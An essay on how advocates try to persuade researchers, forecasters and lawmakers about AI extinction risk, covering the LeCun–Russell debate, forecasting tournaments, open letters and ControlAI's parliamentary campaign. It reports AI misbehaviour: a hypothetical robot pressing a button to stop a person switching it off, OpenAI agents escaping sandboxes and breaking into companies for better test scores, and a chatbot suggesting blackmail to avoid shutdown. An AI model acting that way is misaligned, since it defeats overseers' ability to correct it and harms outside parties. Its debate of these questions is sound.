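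A reader, Elliot Olds, pointed out that the people most worried about AI rely on instrumental convergence, not on a drive to dominate. Russell then offered a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance that the person will interfere, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button.

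Suppose coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button, though nobody gave it any fear, hatred or wish to survive.

LeCun replied that he understood this perfectly well, but that it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He listed five reasons not to worry:

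1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and anyone can turn it off.
2. Its designers would include safeguards in its objective.
3. They would also include a way to add new safeguards when it did something they had not foreseen, much as people use education and laws on each other.
4. Even a superintelligent machine has a body that something much less intelligent can destroy, as a virus can kill a person.
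5. A second machine built only to stop the bad one would win, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

LeCun's second reason does work in the coffee example. If the designers subtract 0.5 points for harming a person, the robot gets only 0.5 for pressing the button, so it does better by taking the 1% risk. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach its off switch, and the designers forgot to subtract points for that, locking the door still earns the full point. Zador suggested, as reassurance, that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone because it could put a force field around the switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

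The underlying disagreement between LeCun and Russell was about whether designers can think of everything that matters, or at least correct their mistakes in time. LeCun cited his employer, Facebook, as an example of correction, because it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the example proved his own point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that was not very intelligent but was very powerful, reaching billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people had noticed the side effects and dealt with them.

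By the end, LeCun had listed what he thought everyone accepted: nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so when something goes wrong. He doubted only that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective could not be changed. Russell had already explained why this is a danger: an AI has an incentive to prevent changes that would interfere with its current objective. The coffee robot, for example, would have a reason to disable LeCun's third safeguard.

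Bengio, who acted as a kind of moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not. He also worried that as machines and organisations become more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. Three years before ChatGPT changed his mind, he already understood the argument well enough to summarise it for both sides.

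LeCun's best point was probably that nobody yet had a design for a machine that could pursue objectives by itself in the real world. He wrote that until somebody did, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels". This was reasonable in 2019, but companies now sell such machines.

### LeCun after the OpenAI breach

Yann LeCun has not changed his mind. About two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. He said they were supposed to be in sandboxes (sealed-off computer systems), "but the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed".

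Less than two weeks later he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). He said that AI could not yet do much more than reproduce human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. He expected it to improve gradually in many areas, so no machine with superhuman powers would appear all at once. He thought developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards.

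LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, since a better one might have held the agents. But in 2019 he argued that only very stupid or incompetent people would build powerful AI without adequate safeguards, and in 2026 he said that many leading AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. If so, the people building the most powerful AI are the careless designers he once thought existed only in a fantasy world. Russell could also accept that the agents did what people asked, because he worries about machines that do what people ask and not what they mean.

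LeCun can still answer that nobody died, that companies will now build better sandboxes, and that this is how engineers made aircraft safe. This is a serious argument, but it depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. He also wants to replace today's systems with a different kind of AI, and he left Meta (formerly Facebook) to found a company that works on it. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, quotes a description of the design, in which the system "by construction" must pursue the goal people give it and respect its guardrails. That would be a big improvement if it worked, but someone would still have to choose the guardrails and could overlook a gap in them.

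### Andrew Ng and Michael I. Jordan

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2023, after AI had improved a great deal, his objection was that nobody could tell him concretely how it would kill everyone. He found it hard to argue with claims that gave no mechanism, because no one can prove that something will never happen. He also argued that AI would help people deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted humanity to survive should want it sooner.

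In his newsletter in late 2023, Ng described an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon emissions and mentioned that people cause most of them. However he phrased the request, GPT-4 never used the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign.

The experiment is a fair answer to anyone who expects a chatbot to misunderstand an instruction by taking it as literally as possible. Modern language models understand that people would object to a nuclear war. Advocates worry more about whether a system will keep caring about such objections under strong pressure to succeed, and about actions that are less obviously terrible. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies to get a better test score, though they presumably "knew" that people would object. Advocates often say that they can't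 predict exactly how a more capable AI would defeat people, just as an amateur can't predict the moves a chess champion will use to beat him. That is true, but it is unlikely to satisfy an engineer, who will want to know why people would have to compete with the AI at all.

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and one of the founders of modern machine learning, objects to the vocabulary. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, quotes him calling superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it, but thinks it is very harmful to technology and to young people when it dominates the discussion. He sees AI as an economic and social phenomenon. As early as 2019, he complained that the name "artificial intelligence" would cause hysteria.

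Jordan supervised Ng's doctorate, and Bengio worked under Jordan as a young researcher, so people with much the same training have ended up on opposite sides. *Why They Disagree*, a study of guests on a popular podcast, sorts the premises behind such disputes into definitions, facts, causes and morals. This helps advocates because each kind of premise needs a different reply. Jordan mostly disputes the definitions, Ng asks for facts, LeCun has a different theory of what causes machines to misbehave, and Page and Sutton have different values. A lecture on instrumental convergence would at most help with LeCun, who has already heard the argument.

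### What the Munk Debate vote can show

On 22 June 2023, in a debate in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Beforehand, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing against the motion, to about 64% and 36%. That swing made LeCun and Mitchell the winners under the event's rules, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

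The winners, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that people would make it docile. Mitchell thought it was a long way off, that AI has no will of its own, and that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. She also argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people want. Tegmark and Bengio had to answer both sets of arguments, and some of their sympathisers thought afterwards that they should have prepared for the familiar reply that people have always been afraid of new technology. Other sympathisers thought Tegmark relied too much on the authority of famous scientists and annoyed the audience by repeatedly asking his opponents for probabilities.

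But a three-point change is too small to need explaining. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Some of the audience may not have replied, and people who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply. Even if 500 people chosen at random had answered, chance alone could have moved the result by about four points.

Munk Debates also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net shift of three points doesn't show that. The shift would be the same if 20% of the audience had switched to "no" and 17% to "yes". To find out how many people a debate persuades, organisers have to compare each person's answers before and after, as Kestin and Soares did with 89 people at Harvard. The Toronto vote suggests that two eminent scientists did not win over a largely sympathetic and supposedly open-minded crowd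 in one evening, but it provides almost no evidence about which arguments failed.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field found that AI experts tend to fall into two groups, those who see AI as a tool that people control and those who see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. People in the "tool" group mostly believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risk. They also knew less about AI safety than the other group, which fits Field's view that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

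However, the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse link and 0 no link. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the idea accounts for roughly 5% of the differences in opinion.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will appear by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs. Many had evidently met the idea elsewhere or worked it out. The most concerned people had gaps in their knowledge too, as they knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

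LeCun stated Russell's argument accurately before rejecting it, and Goertzel had been discussing the subject with Yudkowsky since 2000, so ignorance doesn't explain why they remained unpersuaded. It may explain the views of many less famous researchers who have never had a reason to look into the question.

### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has twice tested what happens when informed people argue about AI risk at length. It held a tournament for 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. The organisers rewarded both persuasive arguments and accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg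 and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Perhaps they had too many subjects to discuss. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone, with 11 concerned people and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and talked by video. The organisers asked them to look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

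| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

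The Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Both groups changed their estimates of the risk by a fifth of the starting value, though almost all of the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group. Its final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many participants said that the arguments were not why they had changed their numbers.

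The forecasts in the lower half of the table are more surprising, because the sceptics were almost certain that very capable AI would arrive this century and thought it had nearly a one in three chance of eventually doing enormous harm. But they expected everything after its arrival to take centuries. They started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when people arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. One commenter on the results suggested that predicting something unprecedented requires a longer argument than predicting more of the same. Another agreed, but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that one that barely changes the minds of a group of excellent forecasters is probably not good enough.

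However, the superforecasters' record on AI is not as good as their reputation. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025. But both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that, for AI advances that did happen, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. This doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong about extinction, but their view relied on slow change, and AI has so far changed faster than they expected.

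The project found that the sceptics cared little for theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them, such as independent testers finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, answering one of the best questions the groups found would close only about 5% of the gap between them. Both groups also said that they would be strongly influenced if their own peers changed their minds. Karnofsky had described himself the same way to Tallinn in 2011. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again after the events of 2026.

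Opponents who work together often fail to agree, even in ordinary science. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had run joint studies with their critics whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Most came away with a more precise idea of when each theory held. An advocate who expects one good meeting to convert a technologist fully is therefore expecting more than scientists usually get from a joint study with their critics.

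### Money, jobs and motives

Each side accuses the other of having ulterior motives. Page had a fortune in Google shares, and LeCun and Ng have both founded AI businesses, so all three would lose money if governments restricted the technology. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, and called Amodei "deluded". Jordan said that young employees who resign from AI companies with a warning get attention and feel virtuous, and that they aren't giving up money as they claim, because they already have their stock options.

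Field's survey allows a rough test. If working for a company made people dismiss the risk, industry staff should be more sceptical than academics. Industry staff were slightly more likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks (an average of 3.57 out of 5, against 3.27). But they were less likely to think that AGI is too far away to worry about, that people can always turn AI off, or that safety work wastes time. Field's percentages imply that there were only about 14 industry staff, so none of these differences means much. Safety researchers differed far more from both groups, averaging 1.57 on the question about overstatement. Their jobs may influence them, but people also choose safety work because they are already worried.

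The superforecasters are better evidence that people can be sceptical without a financial motive. They did not raise their estimate from 0.1% to 2%, though they had little to lose by doing so. The concerned specialists arguably had more at stake, because if they were right, their work was among the most important in the world. Most of them also belonged to a community that shared their opinion.

The charge that warnings about AI are just marketing is unlikely to be true of everyone who gives them. Forlini mentions a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work might cause serious harm. LeCun called fear of AI "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He seems to accept that the fear is sincere, and speaks of "paranoia".

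Self-interest probably leads people to avoid certain questions more often than it leads them to lie. Bengio says this happened to him, even though he had a university salary. He was attached to his research, as both sceptics and advocates can be. Hinton came to fear AI while Google was still paying him, and LeCun left Meta without becoming any more worried, though he now has his own company to protect.

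## Do public campaigns win allies that private persuasion did not?

In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that politicians, television reporters and religious groups would hear nothing about the singularity until it was over. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. By then other advocates were briefing members of parliament and paying YouTubers, and one spoke at a political conference where priests and rabbis gave blessings.

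This change came mainly because many advocates now wanted laws. An advocate can approach donors and scientists one at a time, but a law needs a majority of legislators, who listen to voters. Winning over company founders had also failed to stop them from racing each other. And after ChatGPT came out, advocates no longer needed to tell strangers that AI could hold a conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. This put many people into AI companies, universities and government. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked extinction last among possible worries about AI.

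### Three public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI. Bengio also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by his research institute, Mila. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not apply to all AI research, or to products already on the market.

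Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, an idea that came from Krueger, Bengio's former student. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the sentence was kept short because people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

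The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a call to prohibit superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely.

| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A six-month pause in training the largest models | That the world treat extinction risk as a priority | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met |
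| Some prominent signatories | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio | Hinton, Bengio, Gates | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None | All three | None |
| What followed | No leading company paused | Advocates used the names to persuade politicians | Legislators introduced bills for a ban in 2026 |

The company heads signed the one-sentence statement because it contained so little to object to. Kurzweil had refused to sign the pause letter partly because he found the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague. Amodei opposed the pause but signed the statement. Suppose that 100 famous people think AI is dangerous, and that each demand in a statement puts off a fifth of the remaining signers. A statement with one demand would get 80 signatures, while one with five would get about 33.

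The same vagueness made the statement easy to sign. It does not say who should act, when, or what they should give up, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 90% can both sign it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, and their companies went on building larger models. The open letter of 2015 had attracted AI researchers in much the same way. The two Future of Life Institute appeals would have required these companies to give something up, and their heads did not sign. But even a specific request does not bind the people who sign it. Musk founded a new AI company in the same year he asked others to pause.

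### Briefing British lawmakers

The one-sentence statement of 2023 was most useful for persuading other people. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, began approaching members of the UK's parliaments in late 2024 with no contacts there. Its adviser García Martínez (2025) describes how she raised the subject in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. If she said that AI might cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she had no authority of her own. So she handed over the statement and its list of signatories and explained who Hinton and Bengio were. Some lawmakers noticed Bill Gates's name themselves. The lawmakers then wanted to know why the people building AI had signed it, and she could explain.

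Tallinn had lent his name to other people's arguments in the same way. ControlAI's staff could add weight to an argument without being famous themselves because they had the names of well-known supporters in writing.

ControlAI ended its briefings by asking lawmakers to support a public statement. The statement reports what the scientists and company heads had said about extinction, adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw it early on all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers who had met García Martínez had signed it.

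García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 first briefings by February 2026. Lawmakers attended 126 in person and sent only staff to the rest. More than 100 lawmakers from all the main parties had signed by then. The first ten signatures were the hardest. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until 40 or 50 had signed, when supporters began introducing their colleagues and each new signature took less work.

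The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (May 2026), by lgonza and a co-author, both close to the campaign. It reported 125 supporters after more than 160 meetings. Of the lawmakers who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 supporters, so many of the other 47 or so presumably signed because of colleagues, constituents or the news. About three staff members did most of the outreach.

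The two writers acknowledge that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it one of the fastest, though that depends on what one counts. Only 93 of the 125 supporters sat at Westminster, and about half of those, roughly 46, were among the 650 MPs in the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, though it had a popular cause and rich, well-connected leaders. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change and won a law within about three and a half years. ControlAI's record is impressive for a new and strange-sounding subject, but the campaign has not yet changed the law.

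García Martínez drew several lessons from the briefings:

- Write to people you don't know and keep following up. Nobody was angry with her for it, and some thanked her.
- Start further back than seems necessary. One member of staff thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones.
- Ask what lies behind a vague objection. One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.
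- Give people arguments they can repeat, because a lawmaker who signs will have to explain why.
- Say early what the listener can do. One lawmaker interrupted her to point out that he could go home "very aware" and still not know.
- Tell every party the same thing. A lawmaker's background mattered more than their party.
- Accept the coffee, because people who rush through their talking points seem to be selling something.

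She also watched what lawmakers did more than what they said, since British politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was useless. That was sensible, because the academics Hobbhahn talked to had often agreed with him and then done nothing.

### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI then went further and drafted a bill that would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills proposed by individual members rather than the government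 very rarely become law.

More than 125 lawmakers had supported regulation, but only a little over 70 signed the letter asking for a ban. One would expect a drop when a request becomes more demanding, though the two lists may differ for other reasons, such as the few days that members had to sign the letter. Besides signing, Sobel had written an amendment in March that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, which puts him at the fourth level of response, working time.

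The campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of the news. Sobel introduced his bill seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. By November, when the MP Ben Lake led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, agents had also breached government systems in Australia and the United States (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). But before any of this happened, the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and Sobel had written his amendment. ControlAI probably deserves a good share of the credit for the debates and the amendment.

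ControlAI's approach has also secured meetings with lawmakers outside Britain. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, founder Andrea Miotti (2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed across several countries by March 2026. One employee in Canada met about 100 of them in nine months, and the Canadian parliament held hearings at which Krueger, Tegmark and Miotti all spoke. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Food & Water Watch is collecting signatures for it through its *Congress* petition.

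### Paying video creators

ControlAI reached far fewer people through its own YouTube channel than through creators it paid. The channel's videos in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, the Inquirer reports. A single video that ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

Other organisations have done the same. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make videos and other material about AI safety. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output in that time to be about AI's effects on society. In 2026 a group of creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers launched Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which asks viewers to sign a call for a global slowdown.

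Nobody has published figures on how many viewers changed their minds. SciShow's presenter, Hank Green, took ControlAI's money for the episode but still says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and he wants his viewers to hear several opinions. His doubts make him a good presenter for the subject because viewers are unlikely to take him for a campaigner, but they also mean 1.8 million people heard about the danger from someone who mostly doesn't believe in it.

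The rewards on YouTube can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows about one that flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He found a detail in the company's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video then got 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the paper, but he chose it because it would attract more people, and a creator who does this repeatedly will drift towards whatever sounds most alarming.

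ControlAI also has a tool that helps ordinary people write to their representatives. According to lgonza, its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to perhaps 5 to 10 new supporters in parliament. As a rough comparison, that is at least 1,000 emails per supporter, against about two briefings per supporter. But the emails may have made it easier to get the briefings, and they took ControlAI's staff almost no time.

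### An appeal to American conservatives

Most people who campaign on AI safety in the United States lean to the left. In September 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who calls himself a conservative, spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many who worked for the Trump administration. He argued that superintelligence would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

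Miller spent little time on extinction because he had noticed that many people seem strangely unconcerned when he talks about it. He mostly described what would happen if humanity survived. For example, he said AI tutors would teach children the values of Californian companies, and husbands would no longer support their families. He also compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and said that the industry wanted to build a false god.

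Miller thought the talk went well. He got good questions, and a reporter from Bannon's programme interviewed him. Bannon signed the statement calling for a ban the following month, but Miller should not be credited with that, because Bannon's programme had already interviewed Soares and was hostile to the AI industry anyway.

A reader who disliked the conference's politics asked Miller whether he really opposed atheism and genetic engineering, and thought it would be manipulative to pretend he did. Miller answered that he was now an agnostic, had no objection to modest genetic selection, and thought many atheists in AI safety were too dismissive of religion to reach believers. The last point is a fair reason to speak respectfully to conservatives, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of manipulation, and it fits poorly with García Martínez's advice to say the same thing to everyone. Miller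 also wanted people to treat the builders of superintelligence as traitors. Most AI researchers would dislike hearing that, which is the risk Ruthenis saw in appeals to outsiders.

Other advocates have tried to unite left and right around demands both already share. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists trade unions, Christian groups and the Progressive Democrats of America alongside ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Bannon and Sanders both endorsed it. Its principles include keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. A union can support these because it fears for its members' jobs. The Inquirer notes that these new partners do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They may still help pass a law, but counting them as people worried about extinction would repeat the mistake of 2015.

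### Soares's case for bluntness

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says in its title what Hobbhahn avoided saying in the first half-hour of a conversation. Before publication, its authors sent it to prominent people and asked for endorsements. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, describes the results:

- Of seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.
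- Among people to whom the authors had some distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, most endorsed it.
- Few of the famous strangers they emailed, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, replied.
- Most people who worked in AI declined to comment.
- Most elected officials also declined, though some praised the book in private.

Soares took this as evidence that people are ready to hear about the danger from someone who states it without embarrassment. He argues that when an advocate seems ashamed of the claim, listeners notice and learn to treat it as shameful. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim any of them made was that AI might one day help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence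 wiping people out.

The endorsements are weaker evidence than Soares suggests, partly because someone can recommend a book as important without believing the claim in its title. The book also did best with people its authors reached through friends, which is how private persuasion has always worked. It did worst with AI professionals and elected officials, the two groups that could do most about the danger.

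Soares also disagrees with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and ask for stronger rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped write the bill, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He argues that asking for paperwork didn't fit a belief that everyone might die, and that politicians who noticed this might reasonably suspect another motive, such as protecting big companies from competition. Soares admits that the single veto fits both explanations equally well.

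Some readers agreed with Soares only in part. One pointed out that a person can plainly state a moderate position, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it. Another said that listeners dislike it when someone treats a disputed claim as obvious, because they wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid. A third worried that bold talk of doom sounds like the argument that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention, which people have learned to ignore. Soares replied that he never says the chance is tiny, and that he was recommending plain statements, not arrogance. He is happy for advocates to tell senators that they don't have to agree.

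### What tests of bluntness have found

The audience seems to matter a great deal. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now studies how AI can evade control, practised his pitch on people in bars, airports and taxis. He told the creators in Berkeley that strangers want to hear more when he says "I think we might all die". Researchers had reacted worse to talk of extinction, both in Hobbhahn's conversations and in Gates and Burns's reading test. Soares's event at Harvard increased worry among newcomers but not among experts.

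About half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed signed a statement containing the word "extinction", which everybody had told ControlAI to remove. This looks like the best evidence for being blunt with officials, but it supports a more modest conclusion than Soares's. The sentence containing the word only reports what famous scientists and company heads had said, so a lawmaker could sign it without having any opinion about extinction. The campaign shows that politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction if someone respectable has used the word first.

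None of these tests compares a blunt message with a moderate one on the same kind of listener. ControlAI could do this fairly easily by tossing a coin before each first briefing to decide whether to offer the lawmaker its usual statement or one that mentions only national security. About 270 briefings would be enough to distinguish a success rate of one in two from one in three, and ControlAI had already given 279 by March 2026. It would lose some signatures by offering the less popular version to some lawmakers, but it would learn which version more of them will sign.

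### Opposition, and audiences that already agree

Public campaigns also attract open opposition. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, to unseat politicians they considered unfriendly to AI. These companies and investors would probably have fought regulation whatever its supporters said about extinction, but the campaigns gave them people to attack. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call the advocates "doomers", and David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

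Chris Lehane of OpenAI went further and blamed doomers' language after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares call for laws and treaties in the book, and they can't control every reader. Still, an advocate who tells millions of strangers that a few companies may kill their children runs a risk that one of them will turn violent, which Tallinn did not run when he made his case privately in a Cambridge dining hall.

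Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit that works on fairness in AI, says the money on both sides has polarised the subject. As a result, she says, politicians either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while harm to people's civil rights gets too little attention.

The campaigns may mainly be reaching people who already agree, which is perhaps the most awkward doubt about them. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. People who choose to watch a video about AI killing everyone are presumably already more worried than average. If so, more views will change few opinions.

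But people can agree with a pollster without caring enough to act, and the Seismic Foundation's ranking suggests that few care that much. Some creators also reach audiences the movement never had. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, makes videos about AI and work for viewers who are about 70% women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora. Most of the lawmakers García Martínez met had no settled opinion, because they knew AI mainly as a program that helped them write speeches.

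People who already hear about AI every week from the companies that make it are harder to persuade. Over roughly the period when ControlAI was winning its 125 supporters, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies, while ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers.
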